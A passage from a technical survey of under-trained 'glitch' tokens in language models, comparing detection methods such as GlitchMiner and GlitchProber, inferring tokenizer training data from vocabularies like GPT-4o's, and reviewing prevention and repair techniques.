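This is a first-order approximation, which treats the entropy as if it changed at a constant rate around the pivot. For an example with embeddings of two numbers, put the pivot at (1.0, 2.0) with an entropy of 1.20 and a gradient of (0.5, −1.0). It has four neighbours:

| Neighbour | Embedding | Difference from the pivot | Estimated entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (1.2, 1.9) | (0.2, −0.1) | 1.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.40 |
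| R | (0.8, 2.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | 1.20 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 1.00 |
| S | (1.4, 2.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | 1.20 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 1.30 |
| T | (1.1, 1.7) | (0.1, −0.3) | 1.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 1.55 |

If the program tests two tokens per step, it picks T and Q. It runs the repetition test on both, adds any that fail to the list of glitch tokens, and removes both from the search. It also calculates their exact entropies. If these are 1.35 for T and 1.60 for Q, Q becomes the next pivot and the program searches its neighbours, even though T had the higher estimate.

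In the real program, each step considers 32 neighbours and tests eight. A larger neighbourhood generally made the results worse because the approximation is less accurate further from the pivot. When the search covered the whole vocabulary, it found far fewer glitch tokens. Wu and colleagues normally started from the token with the shortest embedding, but for most models, random starts found about as many glitch tokens.

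GlitchMiner counts a token as a glitch token only if it fails with three different prompts. A token fails a prompt if the model gives any other token a higher probability of coming next. GlitchMiner leaves out special, unreachable and undecodable tokens. The researchers tested it on ten models and reported Detected@1000 and Detected@2000, the number of glitch tokens among the first 1,000 and the first 2,000 tokens it tried. The baseline is Land and Bartolo's ranking, checked with the same three prompts.

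| Model | Detected@1000, ranking | Detected@1000, GlitchMiner | Detected@2000, ranking | Detected@2000, GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Qwen2-7B | 999 | 1,000 | 1,842 | 1,847 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 678 | 744 | 984 | 1,019 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 393 | 396 | 496 | 516 |
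| Phi-3-mini | 398 | 404 | 489 | 517 |
| Mistral-7B | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 574 | 695 | 918 | 976 |
| Average | 553.9 | 612.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner found about 11 percent more glitch tokens than the ranking at both cutoffs, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B together account for almost 80 percent of the additional finds at 2,000. The two methods found nearly the same number in the Qwen and Phi models, and the ranking found more in Llama 3.1 at 1,000 and in Qwen2.5 at 2,000. GlitchHunter averaged only 40.9 and 83.0 at the two cutoffs, but this measure suits it badly because it sorts the vocabulary into groups and does not rank individual tokens.

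The baseline may also have been weaker than it should have been. Wu and colleagues describe Land and Bartolo's method as looking for short embeddings, but for tied models such as Gemma, that method uses the direction of the output embedding instead of its length. If Wu and colleagues used length for all ten models, the two Gemma comparisons understate how well the ranking works.

Where GlitchMiner finds many more glitch tokens than a ranking by weights, the additional ones seem to be of a different kind. The ranking yields few more glitch tokens after those with untrained vectors. In Mistral-7B, the second thousand tokens in the ranking contained only 20 more, while GlitchMiner's second thousand contained 83. Many of GlitchMiner's additional finds are probably tokens with ordinary vectors that the model still fails to repeat, which makes them weaker evidence of a gap in training.

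Entropy can also miss glitch tokens. They had a higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models, but a model can still give a high probability to a wrong answer. If it gives "distribute" a probability of 99 percent when it should repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the entropy is close to zero. GlitchMiner will then find " SolidGoldMagikarp" only if it lies near a token with high entropy.

### Access, cost and assumptions

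| Method | Access it needs | Work it requires | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and verification | Embeddings and probabilities | Three prompts for 2 percent of the vocabulary | Missing training leaves a mark on a token's vector |
| GlitchHunter | Embeddings and answers | Prompts for samples from many clusters | Glitch tokens lie close together |
| GlitchProber | Values inside the layers | Prompts for a 10 percent sample, one pass for every other token, and a recheck | The sample contains the same kinds of failure as the rest |
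| GlitchMiner | Embeddings, gradients and probabilities | One gradient for every eight tokens tested, and three prompts per token | The model is uncertain about glitch tokens |
| Repeating every token | Answers and a list of the vocabulary | At least one prompt for every token | Failure to repeat a token indicates a fault |

Wu and colleagues compare methods by the number of tokens tested and give no running times. That count leaves out GlitchMiner's gradient computations, each of which requires a backward pass through the network. The ranking takes almost no computation once the embeddings are loaded. GlitchProber needs the most memory and depends on its random sample. If only 0.1 percent of a 32,000-token vocabulary is severely under-trained, a 10 percent sample contains about three such tokens, so the classifier must learn mostly from milder failures.

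Efficient searching matters less than it did in 2024. For their GlitchPatch experiments, Tang and colleagues ran three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten models, some with vocabularies of around 250,000 tokens. Someone who can run a model that often doesn't need a shortcut to find the tokens it can't repeat. The ranking is still useful as separate evidence of the cause. A failed prompt alone doesn't establish why a token fails, but if training also barely changed the token's vector, the token is very likely under-trained.

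### Why the counts disagree

Applied to two widely used models, the methods produce these counts:

| Study | What counts as failure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | A probability below 1 percent throughout three prompts | 20 of 639 tested | 556 of 2,540 tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Another token is more probable in all three prompts | 532 of 2,000 tested | 1,164 of 2,000 tested |
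| Zhang and colleagues | A wrong answer to one prompt | 6,425 of 32,000 tested | not tested |
| Tang and colleagues | A wrong answer to any of three tasks (repetition, spelling or length) | not tested | 22,026 of 128,256 tested |

The figures for Llama 2 range from 20 to 6,425, partly because the studies tested different numbers of tokens, but more because their definitions differ. In the earlier example, "ysics" had a probability of 30 percent and "physics" had 40 percent. The token "ysics" is normal under Land and Bartolo's rule. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, it is a glitch token if "physics" is more probable in all three prompts. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, one wrong answer is enough to make it a glitch token.

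Wu and colleagues used Land and Bartolo's ranking, so comparing the two sets of results shows the effect of the definition more directly. In Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 3 percent of the 639 top-ranked tokens by prompting, while Wu and colleagues confirmed 10 percent of the top 1,000. The second share is about three times as high, even though the ranking is essentially the same and the second group extends further down it, where under-trained tokens should be rarer. Wu and colleagues tested the chat version of the model, so post-training may account for some of the difference.

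Wording also matters. Wu and colleagues consider a single prompt fragile because a model may fail one wording of a request and pass another, so they require three failures. They don't report how many tokens fail just one of their prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown. Researchers also choose the model's settings. Tang and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models, so their counts describe the models' immediate answers.

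How meaningful a reported recall is depends on the list of glitch tokens used to measure it. Li and colleagues reported a recall of 63 percent for GlitchHunter, while Zhang and colleagues measured 27 percent for the same tool. The two teams used different models and different lists of glitch tokens, and each team built its list using a behavioural test it had chosen.

Behavioural tests cannot settle which list is right, because the studies have different targets. For studying gaps in training, the best reference is how often a token occurred in the training data. These counts exist for a few open models, but of these evaluations, only Land and Bartolo's comparison with OLMo used them. Running all the prompt tests on OLMo would show which one best separates rare tokens from common ones.

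### Models with closed weights

Many of the most widely used models are available only through a company's website or API, so outsiders can't inspect their embeddings. They can still test for under-trained tokens by asking the model to repeat strings, if they know which strings to try. Land and Bartolo found candidates in published tokenizers, in open models that use the same tokenizer, and among fragments in the vocabulary.

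Land and Bartolo ask the model to reformat a short piece of Python code containing a list of passwords, with each password on its own line. The passwords are the candidate tokens, and the model is told to copy them exactly, however strange they look. Land and Bartolo found that this format produced fewer false alarms than others. They put a label such as a model's name in front of some tokens because models often drop a space after a quotation mark, even before a normal word.

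The tester also has to check that the tokenizer produces the token. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 allows a token to begin with a single punctuation mark, as in "$PostalCodesNL". If a space comes before the dollar sign, the tokenizer splits the text differently, and the model never receives that token.

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open models have adopted or extended the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Land and Bartolo could therefore test OpenAI's models on under-trained tokens they found in open models such as Qwen and Llama 3. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these candidates, including " ForCanBeConverted" and "useRalative". The models replaced the strings with others and then could not tell the two apart, or they repeated themselves endlessly. The list did not apply to GPT-4o, which has a new and larger vocabulary, but an analysis of its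 tokenizer turned up other candidates, including a Chinese character that appeared to make the model end its answer.

The only available tokenizer for Anthropic's models was one for Claude 2, in the company's software tools. No open model was known to share it, so Land and Bartolo looked for long tokens that are part of even longer ones. "BFrontend", for example, is part of "DVBFrontend", and "TrileptonPatTuple" is part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Claude 2.1 failed on some of these candidates. None of them affected the Claude 3 models, which is consistent with comments in Anthropic's software suggesting that the tokenizer had changed. Claude 3 may still have under-trained tokens, because the right candidates for its vocabulary were unknown.

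Mistral had published tokenizers for its open models but not consistently for its commercial ones. Its medium model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, and its large model failed on typical under-trained tokens from Mistral's own smaller models. These failures are evidence of which vocabulary each model uses. The large model also sometimes answered with control markers, including one for calling tools, and Mistral later released an open model whose tokenizer contained the same markers.

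The same kind of test works on models that are too large for most people to run. Willison (2025) describes an exploration of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The models were instructed to repeat a string and add nothing else, but they treated the token " Nameeee" sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

The evidence on closed models since then is thinner. Tang and colleagues state in *GlitchPatch* that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they rely on reports by others, including one from OpenAI's developer forum. The ten models they tested themselves all have open weights. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, they report that glitch tokens from one model can disturb commercial systems and models with other tokenizers, and that they notified nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

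A failure that also occurs with another tokenizer needs a different explanation. The second tokenizer will usually split the string into several tokens, so one untrained vector can't be the cause. The string may be hard for any model to copy, or text like it may be rare in every model's training data. A simple control is to change the text slightly to remove the suspected token, for instance by inserting a space to get "fort awesome". The token is probably the cause if the model then handles the string correctly, but if the error remains, the cause is more likely to be the string itself.

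## What under-trained tokens reveal about undisclosed training data

Developers rarely publish their training data, but many publish their tokenizers, often so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. BPE adds only frequent strings to the vocabulary, so a published vocabulary is a partial record of the tokenizer corpus. How well the model handles a token is evidence about the training corpus. If a string was frequent enough to get its own token but the model can't read that token, the string was probably much rarer in the training corpus than in the tokenizer corpus.

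The inference fails for tokens added by hand, for vocabularies borrowed from another company, and for fragments of longer words. For example, GPT-4o's vocabulary contains 律宾, the last two characters of 菲律宾, the Chinese word for the Philippines.

Adding other text to the training corpus does not by itself explain why a token is under-trained. Suppose a phrase occurs 10,000 times in the tokenizer corpus, and the training corpus contains all of that text but is 500 times as large. The phrase's share may fall by a factor of 500, but the model still trains on it 10,000 times. If the model has hardly trained on it at all, the developer must have removed the text, dropped duplicates, changed its form, or collected the training data elsewhere.

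### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, published a list of its longest Chinese tokens. The longest was an advertisement for free pornographic videos, according to an MIT Technology Review article recorded in the AI Incident Database. The article's reporter, quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*, wrote that more than 90 of the 100 longest came from spam websites. In a version of the article reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2024), Cai concluded that the corpus behind the tokenizer "is not clean". OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions before publication.

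*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more systematic count. Six experts labelled the roughly 1,660 entries with more than two Chinese characters and classed 773 of them (46.6 percent) as polluted, including 459 gambling phrases and 219 from adult sites. The other polluted entries were mostly phrases from video sites and oddities such as "leave something for the master". A model trained on the experts' labels found only 48 polluted tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, 17 in DeepSeek's and none in GPT-4's older vocabulary.

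The exact share is uncertain. Pornography and gambling together make up 41 percent in this count, but the conference version of the paper gives "more than 23%", which Pinheiro (2026) quotes in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*. Even the lower figure is far above the shares in Qwen's and DeepSeek's vocabularies.

Zhang and colleagues then asked OpenAI's models to explain and repeat both polluted and normal Chinese tokens:

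| Model | Has the polluted tokens | Explains normal / polluted | Repeats normal / polluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | No | 86% / 72% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 88% / 44% | 96% / 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 90% / 46% | 97% / 52% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Yes | 82% / 48% | 97% / 60% |

GPT-4-turbo is a useful control because its tokenizer splits the same phrases into shorter, more common tokens. It repeats all of the phrases and explains most of them, so the phrases themselves are not especially hard. The newer models fail because they receive each phrase as a single under-trained token.

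The models don't fail on all of these tokens, however. GPT-4o explained 44 percent, so its training data probably still contained the phrases. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model given one polluted token tended to answer with others. They suggest that it had seen the tokens together in pretraining but not in later stages. They illustrate this with a Chinese news page from mC4, a public multilingual web corpus. The page has normal articles in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, and one gambling phrase appears on it 67 times. A filter that judges whole pages could easily keep it.

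### Estimating a data mixture from merge rules

The order of a tokenizer's merges contains more information than the list of tokens, because each merge joined the most frequent pair at that step. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this order to estimate what share of a tokenizer's corpus came from each language or type of text.

Suppose a tokenizer learned from English and Python code, and α is the share of Python. These invented figures show how often three pairs occur per 1,000 characters:

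| Pair | In English | In Python | In the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| two spaces | 1 | 30 | 1 + 29α |
| t + h | 20 | 4 | 20 − 16α |
| r + e | 8 | 16 | 8 + 8α |

If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, then 1 + 29α ≥ 20 − 16α, so α is at least 0.42. If it merged t and h next, before r and e, then 20 − 16α ≥ 8 + 8α, so α is at most 0.5. Together, these two merges imply that the share of Python is between 42 and 50 percent.

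With more categories and thousands of merges, the same reasoning gives a large set of inequalities. For the merge m chosen at step *t* and every rival pair *p*,

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p),

where αᵢ is the share of category *i* and cᵢ counts a pair in a sample of that category after all earlier merges. The samples are not the original text, so some inequalities will conflict. The program therefore allows violations and looks for the mixture that makes their total as small as possible.

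Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 points for random guesses. For mixtures of five types of English text, such as books, web pages and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points. Those types share most of their vocabulary, so the merges distinguish them less sharply.

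The method estimates that the training text was 99 percent English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63 percent code for GPT-3.5's, and 39 percent non-English for GPT-4o's, with 68 languages above 0.1 percent each. These estimates are probably less accurate than the controlled tests suggest, because those tests used samples from the same collections as the training text, and nobody outside OpenAI can sample OpenAI's collection. The method also has to assign all the text to the categories it is given. It estimated that books made up between 7 and 26 percent of the training text for every commercial tokenizer, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that books may use a more standard vocabulary than the web.

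### From a token's ID to a number of web pages

Zhang and colleagues estimated the frequency of individual phrases by training tokenizers on public corpora and fitting a curve that predicts a token's frequency from its ID. As a test, they estimated that 3.13 percent of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted, nearly one and a half times the true figure of 2.14 percent.

They then applied the curve to token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, and got a share of 0.000085 percent. Allowing for how rarely the name occurs even on pages about her, they estimated that such pages made up about 0.5 percent of the data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name received ID 181,497, close to the real one. Other rates gave clearly different IDs.

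The experiment shows that 0.5 percent could produce the observed token, but a corpus with a different composition might produce it at a different rate. The paper is inconsistent about whether the figure is a share of GPT-4o's Chinese data or of all its data. Most importantly, the estimate applies only to the tokenizer corpus. The paper's tests show that GPT-4o handles such tokens badly, which gives reason to doubt that its training corpus had the same composition.

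The paper also claims that the name "appears" about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello", but this ratio seems to compare how much text the two tokens took up rather than how often they occurred. Their IDs differ by only 1.4 percent, so the curve must give them almost the same frequency. The factor of 2.6 seems to come from a formula that weights tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting two.

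### The embeddings of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They use GPT-4o's vocabulary with extra control tokens, so outsiders could finally inspect the spam phrases' trained vectors. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content.

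That September, an independent researcher analysed the embeddings, apparently those of the larger model. About 936 vectors formed a separate group with lengths around 2, and nearly all of them belong to reserved control tokens. The group also includes bytes that UTF-8 never uses and one garbled five-byte sequence, which may combine characters from two encodings.

Under the simple rule that neglected tokens have short vectors, the Chinese spam should have been in this group or close to it. Instead, many spam tokens were among the longest vectors in the table:

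| Token | Meaning or type | Length |
|---|---|---|
| " accordingly" | English word | 246.7 |
| "The" | English word | 233.2 |
| "гылара" | Abkhaz text | 213.8 |
| "这里只有精品" | "Only fine things here", a phrase from adult sites | 212.4 |
| "彩娱乐彩票" | Lottery advertisement | 207.7 |
| unused bytes and control tokens | none | about 2 |

The researcher suggests that the longest English vectors belong to words common in reasoning and code. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks may have come last, while weight decay slightly shrank all the other vectors, or training may have made especially large corrections to these words. The first explanation cannot account for the spam phrases about lotteries, because coding tasks rarely use them and decay should have shrunk their vectors too.

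A better explanation may be how the optimizer scales its corrections. Common optimizers divide each correction by a running average of the size of recent ones, so a token that reappears after a long absence can receive an unusually large correction. If the token always occurs in the same kind of text, these corrections point in similar directions and add up. The researcher found that the long vectors were more similar to one another than average, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Testing it properly would require training runs with known data.

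One reader objected that the argument about weight decay assumes separate input and output embeddings. OpenAI's model card lists 1.16 billion embedding weights, and one table of 201,088 tokens with 2,880 numbers each has only 0.58 billion, so there must be two tables. The reader also objected that many influences affect a vector's length. This is right about frequency, because we cannot tell from a length of 200 whether a token occurred fifty times or fifty million times.

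The unused bytes in the same vocabulary provide a baseline for judging whether a token occurred in the training text at all. Training never used these bytes as input, and their input vectors ended with lengths near 2, whether decay shrank them or they kept their starting values. A spam token whose input vector is a hundred times as long must therefore have occurred in the text.

### Asking five models to translate the tokens

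The researcher next chose the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked three GPT-5 models and both gpt-oss models to translate each one and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. The published results have 49 rows:

| Model | Right 4 times | Right 2 or 3 times | Right once | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
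| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

As a control, Claude 4 answered correctly every time. It has a different tokenizer and presumably received the phrases in more familiar pieces.

The researcher concludes that the recognised tokens occurred in training and that the others probably did not. The evidence for the first conclusion is much stronger. OpenAI describes a single dataset for both gpt-oss models, yet the smaller one translated "购彩官网" (an official lottery site) correctly in all four attempts and the larger one never did. If both models saw the same text, a model's failure to translate a token doesn't show that the token was missing from that text. All of these tokens also have long vectors in gpt-oss, including those in eleven rows where no model ever answered correctly. The tokens in those rows probably occurred in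 training too, but in text from which the models learned little about their meaning.

Four attempts is also a small sample. One phrase, an invitation code for a gambling platform, appears in two rows, and GPT-5 succeeded at least twice in one and never in the other. The rows may be separate tokens that differ by a space, but if they are the same token, the results are very noisy.

To translate a token correctly, a model needs some exposure to the token itself, but it may also have learned the phrase's meaning from smaller pieces. Chinese has no spaces, so neighbouring characters can change how the tokenizer splits a phrase. What the model learns from the pieces doesn't reach the vector of the whole token. A few examples of the token may be enough, though, if they let the model connect it with something it already knows.

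This argument works only if the test prompt really contained the token, which the researcher recommends checking with a tokenizer tool.

To find out where the phrases came from, the researcher compared the number of correct answers with the number of search hits on GitHub, a code-sharing site that hosts some spam repositories and lists of words for content moderators to block. The rank correlation was 0.448, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The researcher acknowledges that phrases with many hits on GitHub may simply be more common everywhere. Comparing the results with hits elsewhere on the web would help separate these explanations, but even a strong result could not show which copy OpenAI used.

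### Spam phrases in the output of OpenAI's products

In 2026, lottery phrases began to appear in responses to unrelated requests. A developer posting as Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported them in the output of OpenAI's coding agent in the thread *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*. Others in the thread reported the same from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, usually where the model should have called a tool. A later thread, *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, describes the same problem in GPT-5.4. According to Pinheiro, OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem on 24 July. By mid-August, the phrases were also appearing in the titles ChatGPT gives conversations.

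The Chinese technology outlet ifanr supposes in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) that OpenAI cleaned its data after building the tokenizer, so the model never learned these tokens and groups them with gibberish. On this account, when the title-writing model fails to stop in time, it picks something from this group, which is mostly spam.

The failure to stop is plausible, because some faulty titles also contain pieces of the model's reasoning. The rest of the explanation is less plausible, because training should make a model especially unlikely to write a token that never occurred in its training data. Some words in the logs also make sense in context. OpenAI's models label tool calls with the word "commentary", and in the GPT-5.3-Codex log the Armenian word for "commentary" appears near the position of that label, just before a lottery phrase. This suggests that the model has learned the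 meaning of at least some of these stray tokens.

The lottery phrases may likewise come from pretraining text in which they followed one another. One of them, 东臣, appears in a GPT-5.2 log, although none of the five models in the translation test could translate it. A model can learn to write a token in a string of spam without learning what it means. But nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of these products, and, as Pinheiro stresses, the link between the polluted vocabulary and the stray output is unproven.

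### What outsiders can establish about a company's data

Most overstatements come from treating a list of tokens as a measure of how much of the data each kind of text makes up. Language Log takes the finding about the 100 longest Chinese tokens to mean that such phrases make up 90 percent of the language used to train the model. Long tokens are a very unrepresentative sample, because advertisements are repeated word for word much more often than ordinary sentences. The figure is also impossible if Hayase and colleagues are even roughly right that all non-English text made up 39 percent of the tokenizer's data.

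*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) similarly takes GPT-4o's token for "socialism with Chinese characteristics" as a sign that much of the model's training data came from state-controlled media. That token is number 193,825 of about 200,000, so the phrase was only just frequent enough to enter the vocabulary. The phrase is also common in laws, textbooks and academic writing.

Even a correct estimate may describe another company's data. Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so Hayase and colleagues could use only the last 27,744 to study Meta's choices.

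The evidence is strong that Chinese gambling and adult spam was frequent in OpenAI's tokenizer corpus, and fairly strong that some of it remained in the training data of gpt-oss. GPT-5's translations support the same conclusion for that model, but its weights aren't available to check this. OpenAI didn't necessarily collect adult websites, since hijacked news pages and moderators' block lists contain the same phrases. The evidence can't show how much spam remained or whether OpenAI tried to remove it. OpenAI could show how much remained by publishing how often each token occurred in training.

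## Preventing and repairing under-trained tokens

Developers can prevent most under-trained tokens easily before the main training run, while they can still freely change the vocabulary. Changing it afterwards requires retraining at least part of the model, so most repairs keep the existing vocabulary and work around its under-trained tokens.

### Checks before training

To avoid under-trained tokens, developers should use the same program to process the tokenizer corpus, the training corpus and, later, the text that users type. If it converts Windows line endings in one, it should convert them in all three. Developers should also remove duplicates and spam before they build the tokenizer, so that BPE doesn't create tokens for text that won't be in the training corpus. The main difficulty is planning, because any later change to the filters means building the tokenizer again.

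The tokenizer corpus should contain the same kinds of text as the training corpus, but the proportions can differ. In *MUTANT*, Indian-language text made up about 59 percent of the tokenizer corpus and only about 20 percent of the pretraining data. The designers wanted to give each Indian script enough tokens, because tokenizers built mostly from English split Indian words into many pieces. A string from this text is about a third as common in the training data as in the tokenizer corpus, which does little harm when the training corpus is hundreds of times larger, but text missing from training altogether does cause harm. The tokenizer corpus can also be fairly small. In the same study, the average number of tokens per word fell from 2.42 to 1.80 as the corpus grew from 1 to 10 gigabytes, and larger corpora brought no further improvement.

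Once the vocabulary exists, developers can check for unreachable tokens by decoding each entry into text and encoding it again, as Land and Bartolo do. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) applied this check to Llama 2 and found 224 unreachable tokens among 32,000. The check needs no model and hardly any computing time, but it can't find reachable tokens that are missing from the training data. To find those, developers can count how often each token occurs in the finished training corpus, as *Reversible Foundations* did. They have to convert the whole corpus into tokens anyway, so counting adds very little computation.

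Developers can't tell from a count how many occurrences are enough, so it is also worth training a small model on a sample of the real data. If its vocabulary includes dummy tokens, they can rank all the other tokens by how closely their vectors resemble those of the dummies. A trial with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens takes about one 100,000th of the computation of a run with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens. But the trial exaggerates the problem, because a token that makes up one in 100 million of the data's tokens occurs only 200 times in the trial, compared with 200,000 times in the full run. Developers should check each suspicious token against the full count before replacing it.

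### Changing how the vocabulary is built

Several methods remove fragments such as " includ", " delet" and " tremend", which Sun and colleagues found in the Qwen tokenizers. A tokenizer can let a fragment form, then split it again if no later merge absorbs it. It can't just delete the merge that creates the fragment, because BPE needs "entucky" to build "Kentucky". *BPE Gets Picky* and *Scaffold-BPE* remove fragments while building the vocabulary, which makes room for more useful strings. Sun and colleagues remove them from finished tokenizers, so an existing model has to read the few leftover fragments in smaller pieces. Removing fragments makes the tokenizer more complicated and the sequences for misspellings and broken words slightly longer.

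Removing fragments would prevent few complete failures in a large model, since most fragments still occur often enough in a large corpus to be trained. It also would not remove a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is in the vocabulary because it was frequent by itself.

BPE-dropout, introduced in 2020, keeps the vocabulary but randomly skips some merges during training, so the same text is split in different ways. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "lowest" normally becomes "low" and "est", but if the tokenizer skips the merge of "es" and "t", it becomes "low", "es" and "t". The model then gets some training on "es", which otherwise never occurs by itself. If the tokenizer skipped one merge in ten, "entucky" would gain up to 99 occurrences from the 990 cases of "Kentucky" in the earlier example. It also makes models more robust to unusual splits, as Tang and colleagues note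 in *GlitchPatch*. Skipped merges make sequences longer, so the same amount of computation covers less text. Dropout can't help a token whose text is missing from the training data, because there is nothing to split.

*MUTANT* lets BPE merge across spaces for the last 10 percent of its 200,000 tokens, which can create tokens such as "wake up" and "in the morning". The first 90 percent come from ordinary BPE, which never merges across a space. By the time the rule changes, the strings left to merge within words are rare, but many phrases are still common, so the new tokens occur more often in training than further word pieces would. This probably explains why the small models in the study had far fewer suspicious vectors with the multi-word tokens than with ordinary BPE.

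The phrases also reduce the number of tokens needed to 1.12 per English word, compared with 1.37 for a tokenizer of the same size that learns words and phrases in a single stage. But if the tokenizer switches to learning phrases too early, they displace useful word parts. Phrases that cross the end of a sentence can also make a model's output unstable, so the designers had to forbid them.

### Models that read bytes

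A model can also read text byte by byte instead of using a learned vocabulary. It then has only 256 ordinary tokens, and nearly all of them are common. However, the same text takes about four times as many steps to process. Training such a model from scratch also takes a lot of compute, and byte-level models have lagged behind those that use BPE.

In 2026, *Nature* published a method for converting an existing model instead. The conversion takes less than one percent of the usual training, according to LMU Munich's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the preprint *Bolmo*, the same nine researchers (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted Olmo 3 7B with about 49 billion tokens of text, or 0.8 percent of the 5.9 trillion in its original pretraining.

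In the converted model, a small network groups the bytes into patches, which at first match the old tokenizer's tokens. The large transformer from Olmo 3 then processes one vector per patch, and a second small network turns the results back into bytes. Because the transformer works on patches rather than individual bytes, it avoids most of the extra steps. In the first stage of training, the transformer stays fixed while the small networks learn to imitate the original model. In the second stage, all three parts train together.

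The converted model still uses the old vocabulary's input embeddings. To each byte's vector, it adds the embedding of the longest old token that ends at that byte. This changes which embeddings get trained. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the longest match at the "n" of " practitioner" would be " practition", so this fragment's embedding would be used whenever " practitioner" appears. The embedding of "ortunately" would not be used in "Fortunately", because the longer token "Fortunately" also ends at the final "y". The embedding of a string that never occurs stays untrained, but it should do less damage than before, since the model also receives the bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues write that a larger reading network could replace the old embeddings, but would make the model somewhat less efficient.

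Bolmo 7B comes close to the original model on standard tests and is much better at tasks that involve letters. It has 4.5 percent more weights.

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) went further and cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, made up of the 256 bytes, some control markers and placeholders. They used neither patches nor the old multi-byte tokens. The original tokenizer had rarely used the byte tokens for Chinese, so the model read Chinese badly until it had more training, which took 179 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

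The result matched the original within the margin of error on several tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It lost 4 to 6 points on others, including a set of Chinese exam questions and a test of following instructions. On CUTE, a test of handling letters within English words, its score rose from 75.2 to 84.0. But it wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed and took 6.5 times as long to read an input of 64,000 bytes. In one sample, 46 percent of its answers repeated a sequence of eight or more units, which was a new fault. A company that only wants to remove a few hundred bad tokens would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks.

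### Repairs inside a trained model

Training a model on its under-trained tokens is the obvious repair, but it can damage other abilities. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GlitchProber, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 examples of repeating a token. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45 to 23 percent, no better than guessing. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on glitch tokens, its score fell only from 46 to 42 percent, so the damage depends on the training method. Researchers have since looked for narrower repairs.

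GlitchProber repairs glitch tokens by changing values inside the network while it runs. It first records the MLP values of normal tokens in the later layers, then identifies the units that exceed a threshold of 1 for more than 99 percent of those tokens and the units that never exceed it. When a known glitch token appears, GlitchProber adds a constant to the values of the first group and divides those of the second by another constant. With constants of 1.5 and 4, for example, a value of 0.2 that should be high becomes 1.7, and a value of 6 that should be low becomes 1.5. GlitchProber repaired 37 percent of glitch tokens on average with these constants, and 50 percent with constants calculated for each model.

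Such a correction makes a token's values look more normal, but it contains no information about which string the token stands for. It can help only if the network already has that information and something else obscures it. The correction can also do harm, as in Fan and colleagues' tests, where it reduced the Yi-6B chat model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 41 to 11 percent.

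GlitchEdit, from Tang and colleagues' *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, rewrites the token's embedding without any training. As their GlitchPatch experiments describe it, the program mixes the old vector *e* with the average *n* of one to ten normal neighbours:

e′ = (1 − α)e + αn.

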